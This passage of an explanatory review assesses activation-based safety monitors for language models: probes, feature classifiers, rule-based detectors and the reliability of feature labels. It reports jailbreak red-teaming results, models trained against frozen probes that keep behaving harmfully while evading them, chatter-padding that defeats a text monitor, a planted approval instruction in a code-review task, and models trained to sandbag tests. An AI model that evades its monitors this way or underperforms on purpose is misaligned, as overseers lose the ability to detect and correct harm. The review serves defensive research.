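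A second safeguard also adds little if it fails completely under attack. The middle-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on ordinary prompts and blocked 89% of unaltered harmful requests, but it blocked none of the optimised ones. The same kind of probe on Llama-2-7b-chat, which has stronger safety training, blocked 49% of optimised requests. The guard model lowered the attack success rate on Vicuna from 74% to 3%, but a second kind of attack still succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort.

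### Red-teaming the complete system

Anthropic also hired people to attack its complete system, which is called red-teaming. In the version that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to an external classifier. The final score for those conversations is

z = 0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score)

Participants could earn up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to all eight of Anthropic's test questions. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions and each answer had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

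Over about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, participants found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak. The table compares this system with three earlier ones and gives compute relative to the oldest.

| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
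| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The system with the probe has the lowest vulnerability rate, but one discovery is too few to establish an improvement. If it were as vulnerable as the previous cascade, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 1.7 discoveries, with a 48% chance of at most one. Even at the oldest system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. The guarded models, questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests. The saving in compute is much clearer, since the new system needs about an eighth as much as the previous cascade. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*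 reports that it requires about 1% additional compute.

Anthropic measured the refusal rate of 0.05%, or 500 per million queries, by running the system on a month of real traffic without acting on its decisions. The rate is much lower than the 0.38% Anthropic reported for its original classifiers but slightly higher than the previous cascade's 0.036%. It includes correct refusals, so the false-positive rate is somewhat lower.

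These results describe the whole system, not the probe alone. To succeed, an attacker had to keep either the probe's score below the first threshold or the combined score below the second, and also get a useful answer from Claude despite its safety training. Anthropic did not run the same red-teaming exercise against the probe alone or against a system whose probe reads fewer layers. The results therefore show that a dense probe can be part of a strong defence, but not how much the probe's size contributed.

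A universal jailbreak may exist even though testers found none in 1,700 hours. Participants in the official programme found none for the previous cascade either, but experts outside the programme succeeded with substantial effort and automated tools. The researchers also found that ordinary software faults could let attacks through, however good the classifiers were.

### Training a model against its monitor

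Training can also defeat a monitor. A developer might reward a model for lower scores on a probe that detects harmful content. The model could learn to behave better, or it could learn to behave just as badly while producing activations that the probe does not detect.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) varied both how often the probe was updated and how complex it was. The researchers started with two models that readily comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal behaviour. They also trained Qwen3-14B to be more honest. They either froze the probe throughout training or updated it after every step, using the model's current activations.

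The simpler monitor was a single linear probe. The more complex one converted the activation into non-linear features, applied 16 linear boundaries to them, and flagged a token if any of the 16 scores was positive.

Training defeated both monitors when they were frozen. On harmful requests, the training penalty from the probe fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 16-part monitor failed even though its features were sparse and had the same mathematical form as those of a sparse autoencoder, so sparse features alone did not prevent this kind of evasion. The researchers had trained these features to classify text rather than to rebuild activations.

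Continuous updating worked much better. Harmfulness fell with both monitors, and it fell somewhat more with the 16-part one at the same level of general ability. In the honesty experiment, the share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with the single linear probe and to 70% with the 16-part monitor. A monitor with several linear boundaries and no non-linear features did best, at 75%. Adding boundaries therefore seems to have helped more than adding non-linear features.

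The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the models trained with continuously updated monitors, to check whether training had hidden the harmful or dishonest content from future monitors. The table shows the AUROC of the best new probe on held-out examples.

| Model and property | Before training | After training with one linear probe | After training with the 16-part monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
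| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Detection was almost unchanged, and a new linear probe was still enough even after training against the non-linear monitor. But an operator would need labelled examples to fit the new probe, and AUROC does not measure how many harmful cases it would catch at a low false-positive rate. The test examples came from existing datasets, so the results show that the models still represented harmfulness and dishonesty, but not that a probe would catch every harmful answer the models now write themselves.

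The improvement in behaviour also had a drawback. The selected models explicitly refused in at most 1% of their responses to harmful requests. Instead, they often reinterpreted the request as something innocent or produced broken text, especially Mistral. In the honesty experiment, responses remained coherent.

Models trained to evade a monitor can learn to escape some designs and not others. Gupta and Jenner (2025) found in *RL-Obfuscation* that the pooling rule mattered more than the probe's complexity.

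### Few-feature monitors under attack

No published study appears to compare few-feature monitors with dense probes under equally strong attacks. The closest comparison, *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), tests whether a monitor can recognise images that an attacker has subtly altered to mislead Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that processes images and text.

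The sparse monitor counts how many of 256 chosen features are active. The dense one compares the whole activation with the average for clean images and the average for altered ones. The researchers set both thresholds using clean images, aiming for a 2% false-positive rate. They then tested the monitors on the kinds of images used in training, on other kinds (such as medical images after training on ordinary photographs) and on a different type of attack.

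On familiar images, the sparse monitor had an F1 score of 93.7% and the dense one 93.0%. On different kinds of images, the sparse monitor fell to 88.4% and the dense one to 75.1%, mainly because the dense monitor raised many more false alarms. On a different type of attack, the two monitors lost 47 and 43 percentage points of recall. Combining three layers reduced both losses to between 1 and 2 points. Against new attacks, reading more layers therefore mattered far more than the choice between sparse features and whole activations.

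Recall was unstable with fewer than 128 features, so these results are not evidence that a monitor with 10 or 20 features would be reliable. The dense monitor was simpler than a trained dense probe, which might have done better. Most importantly, the attacks targeted the model and were not designed to evade either monitor.

Without a direct test, the formulas give some indication of what to expect. For a linear monitor, the smallest change to the activation that flips a decision has length

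|z| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The number of features does not appear in this formula. A dense probe with 4,096 weights still reads the activation along a single direction, so an attacker only has to move the activation far enough along that direction. A few-feature monitor has the same weakness on tokens where all its features are active. Having more weights therefore gives no protection unless it also increases the margin relative to ‖w‖.

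*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) uses this formula to argue that sparse monitors could be safer. It compares ordinary principal components of images with sparse ones, each of which reads only some of the pixels. Classifiers that used the sparse components lost less accuracy under attack. The paper attributes this to smaller weights, but smaller weights help only if the margin does not shrink with them. Halving every weight also halves the margin and leaves the safe distance unchanged.

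Older research on spam and malware filters suggests that how compact a monitor can be and still be reliable depends on what the attacker can change. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, found that evenly spread weights were the hardest to evade when an attacker could change only a few features, such as a few words in an email. Making the weights sparser removed some of this protection. When an attacker could make small changes to many features at once, a standard penalty on large weights worked better. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) also uses evenly spread weights to make malicious Android apps harder to disguise.

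The same applies to the earlier examples. An attacker who could switch off individual features would need to switch off only one to evade the 3-feature monitor, but eight to evade the 15-feature monitor.

The choice of features matters as well as their number. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) reports that selecting features with evasion in mind forced spammers to change more words at every feature-set size tested, from 100 to 400, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary email. A developer could apply the same idea to a sparse autoencoder by penalising features that attackers can easily switch off.

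However, spammers can change words one at a time, while an attacker facing an internal-state monitor can only change the text and see how the activations respond. One rewording may switch off all 15 features at once, or switch off one and activate others. The 15-feature monitor is therefore probably harder to evade than the 3-feature one, but by less than one would expect from the count of eight. It is harder to predict whether the 15-feature monitor would also be harder to evade than a dense probe. A dense probe has no individual features to switch off, but Alotaibi and Ahmed found that optimised prompts could get past one every time.

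## Whether a short monitor is easier to audit

Because a dense probe has no individual features, an attacker can't switch them off, but an auditor can't read them either. An auditor here is anyone judging a monitor they did not build, such as a regulator or a customer. They would want to know what the monitor responds to, why it flagged a particular case and what it will miss.

A list of features partly shows what the monitor responds to. With 16 features, the auditor has only 16 names and 16 weights to read. But each name stands in for thousands of encoder weights, which nobody reads, so the list is only as informative as the names.

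Few-feature monitors are best at explaining single decisions, because the score is a sum with one term per feature. In the earlier three-feature example, the features contributed 2.0, 0.8 and 0.2 to the score for a harmful request, so the first supplied two thirds of the total. An auditor can compare that feature's name with the text. A dense probe's score is also an exact sum, but none of its thousands of terms has a meaning. The auditor can still see which tokens scored highest, which is often enough to guess what caused an alarm.

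The list of features is least helpful for predicting what the monitor will miss. It may reveal an obvious gap, such as a weapons monitor with no feature for explosives. But Tian and colleagues found that even a feature that looks highly interpretable can miss many matching texts.

### Anthropic's feature classifiers

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic made the original case for auditing monitors through their features in preliminary experiments published in 2024. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to detect prompts about biological weapons. The classifiers could use any of the about one million features in the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, although an L1 penalty limited how many received a weight.

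Features helped most on prompts that looked very different from the training data. The feature-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 on a synthetic test set translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into encodings such as base64, which writes data as letters and digits. The raw-activation classifier had 0.90, and the gap between the two was smaller on the untranslated prompts. In one example, a biology student asked about recovering from pneumonia. The raw-activation classifier changed its answer when the student used text-message spelling, while the feature-based one correctly treated both versions as harmless.

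On the human-written test set, however, raw activations did slightly better than Claude 3 Sonnet's features. This result is probably a better guide to real use, since users write their own prompts. The synthetic sets also contained accidental patterns that could have helped the feature-based classifier.

Bricken and colleagues also trained decision trees, which classify a prompt by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. They chose trees five questions deep, so each tree uses at most 31 features, and at most five of them affect any one decision. The trees were less accurate than logistic regression, though trees built on features did better than trees built on raw activations. A simplified tree used three features, few enough that an auditor could trace every path through it by hand. One feature responded to mentions of dangerous pathogens and the other two to technical steps in using them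 as weapons. The cutoffs were close to zero, so each question was essentially whether a feature was active.

Reading the most heavily weighted features also revealed a flaw in the training data. One feature responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits and italics, and its large negative weight pushed the classifier toward rating prompts as harmless. It was active in 10% to 15% of the examples in three synthetic sets, and most of those examples were harmless. When the researchers removed the feature and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most of the synthetic sets but not on the human-written one. The formatting pattern had apparently appeared in several synthetic sets and improved the classifier's performance on them.

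An attacker could exploit this flaw in both the feature-based and the dense classifier, so hiding the features would protect neither.

### Finding the same flaws without features

The features deserve less credit if a simpler method would also have found the flaw. Bricken and colleagues tried one alternative, reading the texts that produced high values for the individual activation numbers with the largest weights. They found polite closing phrases that had little effect on either classifier. But this was a weak comparison, because a single activation number rarely matches a concept.

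Kantamneni and colleagues used the score of the whole dense probe instead, and found the same flaws in two datasets that they had found using features. In CoLA, the grammar dataset, they listed the sentences labeled "grammatical" that the probe classed as ungrammatical. Most of them really were ungrammatical. For the dataset of AI-written and human-written text, they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text. It scored highest on punctuation, which pointed to the same accidental cue, the final full stop.

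In both cases, though, the researchers first noticed the flaw through features and then checked whether the dense probe would have revealed it. An auditor who did not already suspect punctuation might have read the same list of high-scoring tokens and missed the flaw.

Features also keep different cues separate. If a dense probe relies on both punctuation and text length, its highest-scoring texts may show only the stronger cue or a confusing mixture of the two. A feature-based classifier can give each cue its own feature and weight. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. They also note that public directories such as Neuronpedia already describe many features, which gives an auditor a starting point.

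The deployed monitor doesn't have to use features. A developer can train a feature-based classifier, use it to look for flaws in the data, fix them, and then train a dense probe on the corrected data. Smith and colleagues did much the same before their final comparison.

### Named elements and written rules

Another way to make a monitor readable is to name the things it will detect before training it. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) defines 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust, telling the user to click something, and the topic of taxation. Its monitor detects these elements in a model's internal values and combines them using written rules.

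The researchers trained the detector using about 300 short texts per element, all written by GPT-4.1. They told the monitored model to think about the element while rewriting each text, and recorded the outputs of its attention steps, which feed into the activations, at a range of middle and later layers. A small recurrent network, which processes tokens in order, learned to estimate the probability of each element from five tokens at a time. In the tests, an element counted as present if its estimated probability passed its threshold anywhere in the conversation.

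The rule for phishing, which means tricking people into revealing information or clicking malicious links, is

create content AND (click OR provide information OR personal information)

The monitor raises an alarm if the model is writing something such as an email and at least one of the three elements in brackets also appears. An operator can edit the rule without retraining the detector, and after an alarm an auditor can see which elements were present and on which tokens. Mistakes in the rule are also visible. For example, anyone who compares the paper's readable version of this rule with the formal version can see that the readable one has "grant" where the formal one has "provide".

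The main test covered nine kinds of misuse, each with 100 misuse conversations and 500 harmless ones on related topics. The table shows average results for Mistral-7B. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless conversations that a monitor does not flag.

| Method | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | under 1% |
| Classifier trained on whole misuse categories | 0.97 | 0.92 | 7% |
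| Llama Guard 4 (reads text) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 3% |
| RepBending (fine-tunes the model to refuse) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 2% |
| OpenAI moderation service (reads text) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0% |
| Circuit Breakers (fine-tunes the model to refuse) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 6% |
| CAST (compares activations with set directions) | 0.68 | 0.59 | 60% |
| Google Perspective (reads text) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 2% |
| JBShield (reads activations) | 0.41 | 0.63 | 1% |

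The classifier trained on whole misuse categories is the most informative baseline because it uses the same kind of internal values as GAVEL. More than half of its false alarms came from the phishing category, where it flagged 35% of the harmless conversations. It was apparently trained only on misuse conversations, so a dense probe also trained on harmless lookalikes might have done better.

On ordinary conversations, GAVEL did worse than the category classifier, reversing the earlier result. Rozenfeld and colleagues ran the monitors on 1,000 conversations from two public collections. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of one collection and 0.8% of the other, while the category classifier flagged about 3% of the first and none of the second. At 8.8%, a service with a million harmless conversations would get 88,000 false alarms. GAVEL may flag more conversations because its rules ignore order and distance,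 so two unrelated parts of a long conversation can together satisfy a rule.

The researchers also gave GPT-4 the conversations as text, with the rule definitions in its prompt. It caught 94% of the misuse on average, the same as GAVEL. When the researchers surrounded the harmful content with unrelated chatter, GPT-4 caught only 23%, while GAVEL still caught 94%. However, none of these attacks was optimised against GAVEL's own detector.

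The results for election propaganda suggest that the written rules do not fully describe what GAVEL does. That rule is simply

create content AND electoral politics

A neutral article about how to register to vote would satisfy the rule. GPT-4 flagged 30% of the harmless conversations about elections when it had the rule definitions, and none without them. GAVEL flagged only 1% to 2%. GPT-4 may have applied the rule badly, or the rule may be too broad and GAVEL's detector may respond to something narrower than the element names suggest. In that case, the low false-positive rate depends on a mismatch between the rule and the monitor, and an auditor who read only the rule would wrongly predict what the monitor flags.

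The detector itself is hard to inspect because it reads more than a dozen layers at once and, by the sizes given, has tens of millions of weights. The rule shows which combination of elements caused an alarm, but not why the network classified a sentence as a threat. An auditor can at least test each element separately, by writing new threats and counting how many the detector detects. Some of these tests had good results. Although the element examples were all in English, recall was between 86% and 98% on Spanish and Mandarin versions of four kinds of misuse.

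### Whether a monitor reads the model's own state

An internal-state monitor may be accurate only because the model's activations also represent the text the model has just read. Its accuracy therefore does not prove that it can detect things the text does not show, such as an intention to deceive, as developers often say. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a monitor gains from the computation that produced the model's answer.

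In their main experiment, a model read an anecdote from an online forum and answered whether the writer was in the wrong. The prompt also hinted at the answer the user preferred. The researchers kept only the cases where the model gave that answer, and trained a monitor to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The model answered with a single token and wrote no reasoning, so the transcript did not directly show whether the hint had changed the answer.

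The monitor was a small set of extra weights inside the model. These weights became active only after the conversation ended, so the monitor could read the stored computations from the whole conversation without affecting them. To check that it could detect information absent from the text, the researchers added a random vector to the activations in some conversations and subtracted it in others. Monitors learned to distinguish the two cases.

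The researchers then had the same model process altered copies of each conversation. They reworded the text in one copy, put the exact text into a single message in another, and began a third with an instruction explaining that the conversation was a replay. They trained a separate monitor on each kind of copy to predict what the model had done in the original. The table shows the AUROC of each monitor, along with a simple score based on how strongly the model had originally preferred its answer.

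| What the monitor used | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded copy | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Same text in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Replay with added instruction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original computation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Strength of original preference only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The original computation always had the highest average, but by at most 0.014 over the best altered copy. For Gemma-4-12B, the difference was about 0.004 and could have been due to chance. In a second task, an agent reviewed code containing a planted instruction to approve it, and the differences were about 0.01 on two models.

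Reading the original computation often helped more on anecdotes where rewording changed whether the hint had made a difference. These anecdotes were harder for every monitor, and the simple preference score lost as much as 0.275 of AUROC on them. A test set of mostly easy cases could therefore hide much of this benefit.

Every monitor in Oldfield and colleagues' table except the preference score read activations from a fresh run of the same model, so the table does not compare activations with text alone. They found that running the text through the model again recovers most of the predictive information. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a monitor has found a trace of some computation in the original run that can't be recovered from the text. They also cite recent studies in which predictors that read activations did no better overall than predictors that read only text.

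Whether a monitor is trained on the model's original computation or on replayed transcripts matters little for catching misuse, because the harmful request is in the text and reading it from activations takes little compute. The difference matters more for a monitor meant to detect hidden intentions. If such a monitor relies on a feature called "deception", an auditor should check whether a monitor trained on replayed transcripts does just as well. If it does, the feature may represent how deceptive the conversation looks to the model as a reader. However, these experiments used one-token answers, and the original computation could be more valuable in long tasks where a model plans over many steps.

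### When feature names are wrong or incomplete

A list of features explains a monitor only if the features are labeled correctly. Autoencoder training does not produce labels, so a person or, more often, a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a well-performing label may fail when the data change.

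Some feature descriptions are wrong from the start. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor who trusted that description would have removed the best feature in the monitor. Descriptions still helped in some but not all of the earlier tests on pruning features and choosing components.

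*SAE-Audit* (2026) tested the names given to features in monitors that predict the outcomes of clinical trials. One language model named each feature that a monitor had selected, and another tried to identify the passages where the feature was active, using only the name. In monitors that predicted whether trials would be completed, 46% of sparse-autoencoder features, 25% of individual neurons and 20% of random directions passed. On a harder version of the test, the figures were 25%, 7% and 4%.

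Sparse-autoencoder features are clearly easier to name than the alternatives, but more than half of their names failed the standard test. At these rates, about seven of the names in a 16-feature monitor would pass the standard test, and about four would pass the harder one. If features passed or failed independently, all the names in a three-feature monitor would pass the standard test only about 10% of the time. Rates may differ for safety monitors, whose features describe other kinds of text.

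Developers can filter out features that are hard to name. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), for example, uses a language model to reject features whose activating passages have unrelated meanings. Someone building a monitor can do this less freely, because a feature with a vague name may be one of the best at separating harmful from harmless text.

Even an accurate label can leave out where a feature stops working. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this in Gemma-3-27B with 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts. Karne chose features that responded to both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation, and whose labels described the content rather than the language. Karne then measured how often these features failed to respond to other versions of the sentence. Serbian was especially useful because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic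 letters, and software can convert one to the other exactly.

| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin letters | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic letters | 21.3% | 34.6% |

A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to three versions of a sentence about a Polish skier but not to the version in Serbian Cyrillic. Two language models had each written a set of labels, and both sets gave nearly the same results, so a better labeller would probably not solve the problem. The labels did not indicate which features would fail or in which language.

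These miss rates may overstate the risk for a monitor, because Karne read features only at the last token and used dictionaries with just 10 to 20 active features per token. A related feature might also respond when the expected one does not. But a monitor that reads only a few features may not include the related one, and people who check it only in English would have no warning.

An active feature with a suspicious name is also hard to interpret. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) examined models trained to underperform on tests deliberately. Some of their most active features had labels related to programming errors, hedging and refusal. One, labelled as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be wrong, was more active during tests than in ordinary chats. The researchers treated such features as only weak evidence of deliberate underperformance. The pattern was clearest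 when compared with the original model or a version that a password had restored to full performance, and a real auditor may not have access to either.

Because the feature names are this unreliable, a readable list of features gives the auditor guesses to test, not a verified explanation. A short list makes that testing practical. Suppose an auditor checks each feature on 50 texts that match its name and 50 that only look similar. Checking a 16-feature monitor takes 1,600 texts, while checking a 1,000-feature monitor takes 100,000. Even if a feature responds to all 50 matching texts, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it misses less than about 6% of similar matching texts. The result does not cover languages or formats that the auditor left out.

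Testing every feature also cannot reveal kinds of harm that the monitor has no feature for. To find those misses, the auditor has to run the whole monitor on varied harmful cases, a test that works equally well on a dense probe.
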